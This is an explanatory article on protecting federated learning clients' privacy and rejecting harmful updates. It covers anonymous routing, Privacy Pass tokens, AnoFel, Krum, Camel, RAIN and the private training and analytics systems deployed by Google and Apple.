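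Athanasiou, Jung and Palamidessi (2024), in *Protection against Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning using Unary Encoding*, first tried this with ten clients and very uneven sets of handwritten digits. They encoded the leading decimal places of each parameter in this way and rounded the rest to reduce overhead. Source inference succeeded 14.7% of the time, compared with 44.5% in ordinary federated learning and 10% for guessing. The model's accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 98.1%. The 44.5% is for a server that receives updates with names attached, so the experiment does not show how much the encoding adds to ordinary shuffling.

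The encoding would increase the data a client sends per round from 1.7 MB to about 53 MB, because it uses 1,000 bits for each of the model's 421,642 parameters. The 53 MB excludes the labels the server needs to match each bit to its parameter.

The 2026 paper reduces this cost by sending remainders instead of whole values. Take two hospitals with the values 345 and 210, and divide each by 7, 11 and 13:

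| | Remainder after dividing by 7 | By 11 | By 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 345 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 210 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of the remainders | 2 | 5 | 9 |

The hospitals send each remainder as shuffled bits, and the server counts the 1s to get the bottom row. The only number from 0 to 1,000 that leaves the remainders 2, 5 and 9 is 555, the correct total. Each hospital sends about 30 bits instead of 1,000. Larger totals require more divisors or larger ones.

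In experiments on three image datasets, this method reduced source inference to random guessing without affecting the model's accuracy. It doesn't rely on noise, so uneven data don't hinder it. However, the shuffler must keep its order secret from the server. Athanasiou and colleagues suggest a chain of mixes, one run by each hospital, so that each hospital has to trust only itself. Even at 30 bits per parameter, ten hospitals training the small model above would pass more than 100 million bits through that chain every round.

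The result is much the same as with secure aggregation, including the drawback that the server sees only sums and cannot examine each update for signs of sabotage. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues had preferred anonymous channels to secure aggregation partly because the server could still do this.

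## How can a server reject fake clients and harmful updates it cannot trace?

A training server that can identify its clients can limit each to one update per round, give less weight to those with a poor record and ban any that sabotage the model. These measures all depend on an identity that lasts from one round to the next, which an anonymous channel removes.

Suppose 100 watches each send the value 1 for some parameter, and an attacker sends −3. The average is 0.96, so the attack hardly matters. If the attacker sends 50 such updates, the average becomes −0.33 and the model moves the wrong way. On direct connections, the server might notice that 50 updates came from one account. Behind a mix network, it sees 150 messages without names. (In a weighted average, one update that declares 50 times as many records as the others does the same damage, so the server also has to cap the weights.)

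A fixed pseudonym would restore the server's control over clients, but it would also link each client's updates. TorMentor links updates in this way so that it can set harder puzzles for clients that have sent harmful ones. Cryptography can control who takes part, and how often, without pseudonyms, but detecting whether an anonymous update is harmful is much harder.

### Tokens that the issuer cannot recognise

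Privacy Pass is an architecture that the IETF, the main standards body for the internet, published in 2024. It lets a client show that it has passed some check without showing which client it is. One version uses blind signatures, another of Chaum's inventions. In the sleep study, it could work like this:

1. The watch convinces an attester, such as its manufacturer, that it is a genuine device.
2. It picks a random number, disguises it and sends the result to an issuer.
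3. The issuer signs the disguised number.
4. The watch removes the disguise. It now has a valid signature on the original number, which the issuer has never seen.
5. The watch sends this number and signature, together called a token, along with its update. The server checks the signature and rejects any token that it has already received.

Real keys are 2,048 bits long, but a toy example can use remainders after division by 33, a public exponent of 3 and a secret exponent of 7. The watch picks the number 5 and the disguise 2, computes $5\cdot2^3=40$, and sends the remainder, 7. The issuer computes $7^7$ and returns the remainder, 28. The watch divides by 2 and gets 14. Anyone can check that 14 is a valid signature on 5, because $14^3=2{,}744$ leaves a remainder of 5. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, from which it can learn nothing about the number 5.

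The issuer can limit each watch to one update per round by giving it a single token that is valid only for that round. *Rate-Limited Token Issuance Protocol* (Hendrickson, Iyengar and colleagues, 2022) specified a variant of Privacy Pass that limits how many tokens an anonymous client can get for each website. That draft has expired, but newer ones propose similar limits.

Tokens can still reveal which client sent an update. As with Oblivious HTTP, a separate key for each client would make the clients recognisable. If a watch fetches a token seconds before it uploads an update, the request and the upload are also easy to match by timing, especially if one company runs both the issuer and the server.

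Tokens also do not let the server ban attackers. If an update turns out to be harmful, neither the server nor the issuer can tell who received its token, so the attacker can collect another in the next round.

### Proving membership of a list

A client can avoid asking for a token every round by proving that it belongs to a registered group. It first publishes a commitment to a secret, which hides the secret and prevents the client from changing it later. In each round, the client attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the secret behind one of the group's commitments, without revealing which one.

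A hash tree keeps the proof short. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single value remains. To show that an envelope belongs to a list of 512, a client needs nine hashes, one for each level. The zero-knowledge proof hides these hashes too.

AnoFel, the system that Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi designed to hide who takes part in a study, uses such proofs for both registration and training:

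1. A certifier, such as a hospital or the watch's manufacturer, signs a hash of the client's dataset together with the client's public key.
2. The client posts a commitment to both on a public bulletin board. It adds a proof that one of the approved certifiers signed them, without revealing which, since a cancer clinic's signature would say a lot about the data.
3. In each round, the server posts the current model on the board. Everyone reads the same copy, so the server cannot give one client a specially altered model.
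4. The client encrypts its update for a committee of aggregators and posts it with a proof that it is registered. It uses a new signing key every time, so its posts cannot be linked by their keys.
5. The aggregators add up the encrypted updates, add encrypted noise and jointly decrypt the total.

Decryption requires $t$ aggregators, and AnoFel assumes that at most $t-1$ are corrupt. In the committee of three used in the tests, at most one member can be corrupt.

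In the anonymity game described earlier, the attacker has to guess which of two honest clients trained. The attacker may also control $t-1$ aggregators and sees the board and the new model after every round. To prove that this gives no useful advantage, Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi start with the case in which the first client trained and replace one ingredient at a time, for instance a real proof with a simulated one, until they reach the case in which the second client trained. If the cryptography is sound, the attacker can't notice any single replacement and so can't tell the two cases apart. Their proof requires at least two honest clients in every round.

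The game leaves out the network. A server that sees which address posts to the board can identify the client despite the proofs. Feng and colleagues list AnoFel among systems that protect the network layer, but Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi explicitly exclude that layer. They say that clients would also need an anonymous network, and that clients not training would have to send dummy updates. The aggregators would then have to leave out the dummies without learning which updates they were. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi leave this to future work.

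### What AnoFel costs

The largest test used TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, and a model with 832,000 parameters:

| | 16 clients | 512 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Time to create a membership proof | 0.80 s | 1.25 s |
| Client's total time per round | 7.8 s | 8 s |
| Share of that time due to AnoFel | 48% | 46% |
| Each aggregator's time per round | 30 s | 504 s |

Adding clients has little effect on each client but increases the load on the aggregators. Encryption enlarges each update from 1.6 to 124 MB, so with 512 clients each aggregator downloads about 63 GB per round. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi estimate that a full round takes about 70 seconds if a blockchain serves as the bulletin board, but they use the aggregation time for 16 clients. With 512 clients, a round would take about nine minutes.

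The noise also makes the model less accurate. With 256 clients and uneven data, accuracy on TinyImageNet fell from 44.1% to 32.9%. It fell from 88.9% to 85.2% on CIFAR-10 and by only 0.2 points on MNIST's handwritten digits.

AnoFel checks clients strictly when they register but assumes that they follow the protocol afterwards. The membership proof shows that a sender is registered but not how many updates it has sent, so a dishonest member could post 50. The aggregators could not inspect these updates individually because they decrypt only the total. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi suggest that clients could also prove that they trained correctly on their registered data, but have not built this.

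### Choosing the update with the closest neighbours

A server or client that can read individual updates can compare them without knowing who sent them. Krum, a rule published in 2017, assumes that at most $b$ of $n$ updates are false. It scores each update by summing its squared distances to its $n-b-2$ nearest neighbours, and keeps only the update with the lowest score.

Suppose seven hospitals send values for one parameter. Five honest ones send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, and two dishonest ones send −5. The plain average is −0.66. With $b=2$, Krum scores each value by summing its squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. The value 1.0 has the lowest score, $0.1^2+0.2^2+0.2^2=0.09$. Each −5 has one identical neighbour, but the next two are far away, which gives it a score of about 68.

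Krum's guarantee requires

$$n>2b+2 .$$

This ensures that there are too few dishonest updates to fill one another's lists of neighbours. If three of the seven hospitals were dishonest and Krum were set to tolerate three, it would score each update against only its two nearest neighbours. Three identical false values would then each score 0, and Krum would choose one of them.

Feng and colleagues added a version of Krum to UnlinkableDFL, their system in which clients act as mixes. Each client applies the rule separately to each part of the model, using whatever anonymous fragments it has for that part. In a test with 20 fully connected clients, up to ten either trained on false labels or added strong noise to their updates. Plain averaging lost accuracy with false labels and collapsed with the noise. With Krum, accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack for up to eight dishonest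 clients, the most that Krum's condition allows, and often for more. Krum failed when ten clients used false labels.

Krum tolerates fewer false versions in a sparser network. In UnlinkableDFL's default layout, a client has 12 others within two hops. Counting its own, it has at most 13 versions of each fragment, so Krum can tolerate five false ones. If clients send only a tenth of their fragments, which makes the clients harder to recognise by content, each client receives an average of 1.2 versions of each fragment, or 2.2 counting its own. Krum needs at least three, even when none are false.

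The user also has to set $b$ in advance, since it cannot be calculated from the fragments. The limit applies to the number of false fragments, so basing it on the number of attackers is wrong if one client can send many versions of the same fragment. Krum therefore still needs some control over which clients send which fragments.

Krum also works poorly in the shuffle model, where clients add noise to their updates. Averaging thousands of updates cancels most of the noise, but Krum returns a single update with all its noise.

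### Camel checks the servers

In the shuffle model, the shuffler may also cheat. *Camel* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, 2024) therefore splits the shuffler's work among three servers and assumes that at most one is dishonest.

In Camel, a client sends 129 bits for each gradient, however large the model is. The message contains a 128-bit seed, from which the client and the servers can generate the same random direction, and one bit that indicates whether the gradient points along that direction or against it. The client sometimes deliberately sends the wrong bit to provide privacy.

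In Camel, the client splits its message between two of three servers. All three servers then help apply three secret reorderings, and no server knows more than two of them. Each message carries a checksum made with a secret key, which reveals tampering. An earlier protocol tested these checksums only at the end, which let a dishonest server check a guess about where one message had ended up. Camel prevents this with extra tests during the shuffle. Afterwards, two servers calculate the new model separately and compare results. If any check fails, training stops.

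With 100 clients, 400 gradients and a model of 199,210 parameters, each client sent 0.25 KB per round and the servers took 0.9 seconds. Without the compression, they took 376 seconds. These times come from one workstation with simulated network delays. The main drawback was lower accuracy. On MNIST, it was 84.8% at a total $\varepsilon$ of 10, compared with 99% without privacy.

All these checks concern the servers. A valid checksum shows that nobody changed a message after the client sent it, but the client may have sent a harmful one. Xu and colleagues point out that Camel's servers can read individual gradients after shuffling, so in principle they could filter out harmful ones, which is difficult with secure aggregation. The researchers did not test such filtering. A rule like Krum, which selects gradients by their distance from others, would have little useful information, because every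 gradient the servers recover is a random direction, and two random directions in 199,210 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

### RAIN checks the updates

*RAIN* (2026) tested existing filters on shuffled, noisy updates when 20% of clients were malicious. Two filters based on geometry reached about 90% accuracy without shuffling but fell below 45% with it. Two that rely on clients' reputations fell below 60%.

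RAIN's own filter uses only the sign of each parameter's change. Clients add noise, then send +1 or −1 for every parameter. The system compares these signs with a reference direction, calculated from about 100 public examples. If $d_i$ is the share of signs in update $i$ that disagree with the reference, the update's weight is

$$w_i=\frac{\max(0,\tau-d_i)}{\sum_j\max(0,\tau-d_j)} .$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the median disagreement plus a margin that depends on how much the updates vary. Suppose five updates disagree with the reference on 30%, 32%, 34%, 36% and 70% of signs. With a margin of two robust standard deviations, $\tau$ is about 40%. The first four updates get weights of 36%, 29%, 21% and 14%, and the fifth gets zero.

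On MNIST, RAIN kept about 80% accuracy even when 90% of the clients were malicious. Krum could not do this because it relies on honest updates outnumbering false ones, while RAIN measures agreement with the public examples instead of with other clients. RAIN therefore relies on a trustworthy person to choose those examples.

Two servers shuffle and filter data split between them, so neither should see an individual update. Checksums are meant to reveal any message that a server drops or changes. *RAIN* states that neither server learns the shuffled order. But in the protocol it describes, both servers derive all the reorderings from a shared seed, so each could work out the order. Unless the real system does this differently, the shuffle hides nothing from the servers.

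In the tests, each client sent 25 KB per round for MNIST and 76 KB for Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The servers took about one second. *RAIN* reports 26 to 28 KB for Camel, about a hundred times the figure in Camel's own paper, so the comparison is unreliable. The accuracy figures for Camel also differ. At $\varepsilon=10$ on MNIST, *RAIN* reports 80.6% for Camel, whereas Xu and colleagues measured 84.8%. *RAIN* reports 87.6% for its own method.

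### Fake people and unusual patients

Tokens and membership proofs are only as reliable as whoever issues the credentials. An attester that accepts invented patients gives each of them a valid token. A phone maker such as Apple can require a genuine device, which makes fake clients more expensive, but a study that recruits patients through clinics has to trust the clinics.

AnoFel makes a dishonest certifier hard to catch. Its proofs hide which certifier approved a client, so organisers who notice many fake clients cannot tell who approved them. Adding certifiers hides each client's background better but also gives an attacker more organisations to bribe or deceive.

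Filters, by contrast, may reject honest clients. If the hospital that sent 1.5 in the Krum example were a cancer centre that sent 3 instead, Krum would still choose 1.0, and the centre's patients would have no influence on that parameter. RAIN would give the centre no weight if its updates differed too much from the public examples. *RAIN* notes that distance-based filters break down when honest updates are diverse. It also says that it assumes clients have similar data, although its experiments include some uneven splits. Feng and colleagues used nearly even splits by default.

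Both papers judge their filters mainly by the model's overall accuracy, which might hardly change if one cancer centre dropped out. A server that knew its clients could ask the centre about its unusual updates and decide to keep them, but when updates are anonymous, it cannot use this check to tell the centre from a saboteur. Clients with unusual data are also the easiest to recognise by their updates, so they may take the greatest privacy risk for a model that does not account for their patients.

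## What do deployed systems use, and what do they add to it?

Several large companies have put anonymising relays into their products. In the published examples, the relays carry statistics, such as how often people use a feature, or queries, such as a request to an AI model. These messages are short, and a device may send only one. These deployments show that relays can work at scale, but not that they can carry large model updates from the same clients round after round.

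No large training system is publicly known to use Tor or a mix network. Google's account of its training system describes strong protection for the content of clients' data, but no relay to hide the clients' addresses.

### How Google trains its keyboard

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android, predicts the next word with models trained on what people type. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) reports more than 30 such models, with a central differential privacy $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69. It describes an $\varepsilon$ of 10 as a reasonable guarantee and 1 as a strong one.

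In Google's older system, phones computed the updates, and secure aggregation limited what the server could see of each one. Phones had to stay online through several exchanges of messages, and *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) says this requirement has kept secure aggregation from wider use. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) says the method is also hard to scale and vulnerable to Sybil attacks. Users could inspect the software on their phones, but they couldn't check what the server did.

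*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Google now also uses to train Gboard models. It relies on trusted execution environments, a newer form of the protected hardware used in Prochlo and MixNN.

1. Google publishes the training program, and the software that runs it, in a public log that anyone can inspect.
2. A phone fetches an encryption key from a key service, which also runs in protected hardware. It checks that the log lists both the service's software and the training program.
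3. The phone encrypts its training data, attaches a policy that names the permitted program, and uploads the result once.
4. Before a server can decrypt anything, its processor has to produce a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. This is called attestation. The key service releases the decryption key only if the fingerprint matches the policy.
5. The program trains the model for thousands of rounds inside the protected hardware and releases only versions to which it has added noise.

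Phones therefore upload their training data rather than model updates. By the usual definition, this is no longer federated learning. In 2024, Google researchers proposed defining federated learning by whether clients control who may use their data and for what, rather than by where the computing happens.

The change makes training much easier to schedule. The older system could use only phones that were charging and on Wi-Fi at the right moment. In 38 days, it trained a Japanese model on data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. It can also space out each phone's contributions. In 5,000 rounds of training an English model, it used each phone's data at most three times, compared with eight in the older system, and needed 46% less noise for the same guarantee.

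Google then compared a model from the new system with the existing English one in a live test, with 3.5 million devices in each group. People typed about as fast and corrected about as many suggestions with either model, although the new one used only a third of the privacy budget. The budget, which Google states in zCDP, a variant of differential privacy, fell from 0.641 to 0.215. By the standard conversion with $\delta=10^{-10}$, $\varepsilon$ fell from about 8.3 to 4.7. The guarantee is still loose, because at 4.7 an attacker who starts out 50% sure of a guess about someone's data could in principle become 99% sure.

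The log lets outsiders check that the program adds its noise. The key service also stops the operator from running a round twice. Otherwise, the operator could collect two versions of the same model with different noise and average some of the noise away. If the program crashes in round 206 after releasing a model in round 200, it can restart only from the end of round 200 or later.

This design avoids two weaknesses of anonymous routing. A phone uploads only once, so an observer can't compare rounds to carry out an intersection attack. The operator also can't look for fingerprints in individual updates, because it never receives them.

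Although nobody can read an individual contribution, the operator can still see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round. If it couldn't, Google could claim the extra privacy from sampling clients at random, and so prove a lower $\varepsilon$ with the same noise. Daly and colleagues suggest that the system could shuffle the uploads verifiably, or that the program could request more uploads than it needs, so that the operator wouldn't know which ones it used.

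A failure of the hardware would be more serious than in the older system, because it could expose what people typed and not just the updates computed from it. Decryption keys expire, which limits how long an upload stays at risk, but Daly and colleagues say the key service enforces expiry only on a best-effort basis. The largest model Google had trained this way was small, at 10 million parameters, and Daly and colleagues expect much larger ones to need protected graphics processors.

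### Apple's design for hiding who took part

In *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis*, Talwar, Jina and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, describe a system that hides participation by design. They intend it for both statistics and model training. In training, a round would go like this:

1. The operator publishes a "recipe", which specifies the computation, the noise, the probability that a device takes part and the minimum number of contributions.
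2. Each device decides at random, with that probability, whether to take part. If it does, it computes an update and adds noise.
3. The device splits the noisy update into two random shares and encrypts one for each of two servers, the leader and the helper.
4. It sends the shares through a chain of relays that hides its address. It attaches an anonymous token, such as one from Privacy Pass, which allows it to contribute only once.
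5. Each server adds up the shares it has received. The two combine their sums only if enough devices have contributed.

Suppose two devices hold the values 7 and 12, and everyone keeps only the last two digits of any number. The first device sends 62 to the leader and 45 to the helper, and the second sends 90 and 22, so each server receives only random numbers. The leader's total is 52 and the helper's is 67. These add up to 119, or 19 after dropping the first digit, which is the sum of 7 and 12.

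Secret sharing hides what each device sent, and the relays hide which devices sent anything. Talwar and colleagues give an example of how much hiding participation improves privacy. Each device has a 2% chance of taking part in each of 2,500 rounds, so it contributes about 50 times. With the same noise, a careful calculation gives $\varepsilon\approx8.3$ if the server knows who took part in each round, compared with $\varepsilon=0.8$ if it doesn't. An attacker who starts out 50% sure of a guess about a device's data could then become at most 69% sure (leaving aside a very small chance of failure), instead of 99.98%. The model is equally accurate in both cases, because the computation is the same.

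In Apple's design, the devices choose whether to take part, which keeps the sample secret from the server, but they then need a way to send their contributions unobserved. Every device could instead send a contribution in every round, with those not taking part sending shares of zero. At a participation rate of 2%, that would mean 49 dummy contributions for every real one, which Talwar and colleagues consider impractical. They therefore recommend relays, without specifying a kind. They assume in their proof that the relays work, so the proof does not cover traffic analysis.

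Devices also fetch their anonymous tokens at random times and store them, so nobody can match a token request to a contribution by its timing.

### When part of Apple's design fails

Individual contributions stay private as long as one of the two servers is honest. Both must be honest for the result to be accurate, because either one can ruin it.

Dishonest devices can do less harm than in the systems that accept any update, because each device proves to the servers, without revealing its update, that the update doesn't exceed a fixed size. If 100 devices in a batch of 10,000 are dishonest, they can shift the average by at most 1% of that size. The check doesn't restrict the direction of an update, so small but harmful updates still pass.

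The tokens make it harder to isolate one person's update by filling the rest of a batch with fake ones. Because the recipe is public, the operator also can't secretly send a different one to a single person. The servers can also reject a batch if contributions arrive at more than twice the expected rate. If this ensures that at least half of the devices are honest, $\varepsilon$ increases by a factor of only about 1.4.

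Someone who takes over both servers can recombine the shares and read each noisy update, but not its sender's address. The updates then have only the protection of the shuffle model, which can still be good for statistics. With a local parameter of 4 and 10,000 reports, Talwar and colleagues calculate a central $\varepsilon$ of 0.61. They acknowledge that the protection is typically weaker for model training. To limit the damage, the servers can add up contributions in small groups and delete the individual shares, so that an intruder would have to break into both at nearly the same time.

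Talwar and colleagues allow one organisation to run both servers in separate departments, since an attacker would then have to break into two places. This protects users from an intruder or a single dishonest employee, but not from the organisation itself. Damie and colleagues would not count such servers as independent. Talwar and colleagues agree that separate organisations would be much better, and hope companies will eventually offer helper servers as a service.

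### What Apple says it runs

Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes a working system with several of the same parts. The system counts which kinds of photos people take at popular places, so that the Photos app can choose better cover pictures. An iPhone picks one pair of place and category at random, such as Central Park and "person", adds noise and splits the result into shares for two servers, a leader and a helper. With at least 150,000 devices in each group, Apple learned the frequencies of 4.5 million such pairs. The article doesn't mention a relay or specify whether different organisations hold the two servers' keys.

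*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes how Apple finds popular requests for Genmoji, its AI-generated emoji. Apple queries devices about whether a certain phrase has appeared on them, and they return a signal that is sometimes random. Apple states that this signal is not associated with an IP address or an account, but does not explain how it removes the address. It uses the same method to find which invented emails most resemble real ones, and those emails can then help train or test a model. In both cases, the devices send only short responses, not model updates.

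Apple also trains models on people's devices. Daly and colleagues mention models for Siri's speech recognition and for Apple's keyboard. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes another, which predicts which app a user wants when they ask the virtual assistant to do something such as play music. Devices send their updates to a central server, which combines them under differential privacy. In simulations with $\varepsilon=2$ and 10,000 devices per round, the model chose the right app 85.2% of the time, compared with 85.6% for one trained without these protections. With 1,000 devices per round, accuracy fell to 83%. These results show that private training can work well for a small task with many devices, but they don't test anonymous routing.

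### Oblivious HTTP in products

Oblivious HTTP, which separates a relay that sees addresses from a gateway that sees content, has found several uses outside training.

Divvi Up lets software makers collect statistics through two servers, much as in Apple's design. Each server receives only shares of the data, but without a relay, the servers can also see the devices' addresses and which survey they are answering. *Oblivious HTTP now available on Divvi Up* (Geoghegan, 2024) announced a gateway that solves this problem. The software maker has to find a separate relay operator, such as Fastly or Cloudflare, which carry web traffic for others.

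Geoghegan recommends using the relay only when devices upload their reports. The organisations that process or receive the statistics have to log in, so hiding them would be pointless. Devices also fetch the gateway's encryption key directly, so Divvi Up can see that an address might take part in some survey, but not whether it does or in which one.

Firefox has used the same two techniques. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) cites a Mozilla announcement of a partnership to bring Oblivious HTTP to the browser, along with Prio, the two-server method on which Apple's design is based. Geoghegan mentions that Firefox also used Oblivious HTTP for Review Checker, which judged how reliable product reviews were, and that Apple uses it for Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI models for iPhones and other devices. Both of these serve queries, and Geoghegan does not name the relay operator for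 either.

Google's *Partnering with Fastly* describes a safeguard in FLEDGE, a system for showing targeted ads without tracking people across websites. Chrome shows an ad only if it would reach at least 50 people within seven days, and a Google server keeps the count. Fastly runs Chrome's relay on Google's behalf, while Google runs the gateway and the counting server. The two companies are separate but have a business relationship. Chrome fetches the encryption key directly from Google, so users have to trust Google to give every browser the same one.

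Some of these services have since closed or lost their purpose. Mozilla shut down Review Checker in June 2025, and in October 2025 Google announced that it would retire FLEDGE, by then called Protected Audience. The accounts of Divvi Up's gateway and Firefox's measurements date from 2024 or earlier, so it's unclear whether either still runs in late 2026.

### What each protection covers

Anonymous routing hides where an update came from, and some designs also hide who took part. The other protections mostly hide what the update contained. The operator can still record the address of every connecting device if the system uses only secure aggregation or attested hardware, and can still read every update if it uses only anonymous routing.

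*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main kinds of secure aggregation. In one, clients share secrets with one another so that a single server can read only the total of their data. In the other, clients split their data between servers whose operators don't collude.

| Protection | What it hides | From whom | What clients must trust | What happens if that trust fails |
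|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous routing | The sender's address, and in some designs who took part | The server; with a good mix network, also people watching the traffic | Relay operators not to pool their records | The server can attach an address to each update |
| Secure aggregation | Each client's update, but not the total | The server or servers | At least one honest server, or enough honest clients | The server can read individual updates |
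| Attested hardware | The data and everything computed from them before release | The operator and its staff | The chip's manufacturer, and whoever checks the published program | An attacker can read whatever the hardware was processing, possibly raw data |
| Local noise | The exact update | Everyone, including colluding relays and servers | Only the software on the client's own device | Anyone who receives the update sees it without enough noise |

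Local noise doesn't require trusting anyone else, but it reduces accuracy the most. Secure aggregation and hardware need only enough noise to mask the total. None of the first three methods stops the finished model from revealing information about the training data, so Google and Apple combine them with differential privacy.

### Which combinations designers recommend

Researchers regularly find ways to extract information from attested hardware, according to Gascón and Raykova, who expect this to continue. They therefore run secure aggregation inside the hardware. Each device encrypts its data and sends it in one message. The server can add up the encrypted messages, and small committees of other devices help it decrypt only the total, with noise added. Someone who breaks into the hardware finds encrypted contributions and a noisy total. Google built this for SafetyCore, which warns Android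 users about unwanted content, and will use it to measure how well those warnings work.

That combination suits sums, but some analyses require access to individual data. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google studies its Recorder app. A language model inside protected hardware reads transcripts from consenting users and sorts them by topic. Only the counts leave the hardware, with enough noise to give $\varepsilon=1$. Even a query written to single out one user would produce only these noisy counts. But the transcripts are readable inside the hardware, and Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge that the guarantee is subject to the hardware's known weaknesses. Google's keyboard training has the same exposure. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes a related system that finds new words people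 type in Gboard.

Talwar and colleagues wrote before Google moved its keyboard training into such hardware. They called the approach difficult to scale and maintain, cited attacks that had broken it, and instead combined local noise, secret sharing, relays and anonymous tokens. Google's results weaken the objection about scale and maintenance for small models, but the objection about attacks still applies. Geoghegan recommends nearly the same combination for Divvi Up, which in 2024 had secret sharing, a gateway and a separate relay but still lacked anonymous tokens and differential privacy.

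The choice between relays and hardware also depends on the kind of noise. Google's training method adds noise that is correlated across rounds, so part of it cancels out over time. This gives good accuracy without a secret sample, but someone has to generate the noise centrally, which protected hardware can do in a way that outsiders can check. In Apple's design, each device adds independent noise, and the system relies on hidden participation to keep the total privacy loss low. Apple's privacy calculation therefore depends on an anonymous channel. Google's system already works without hidden participation, though adding it would improve the system.
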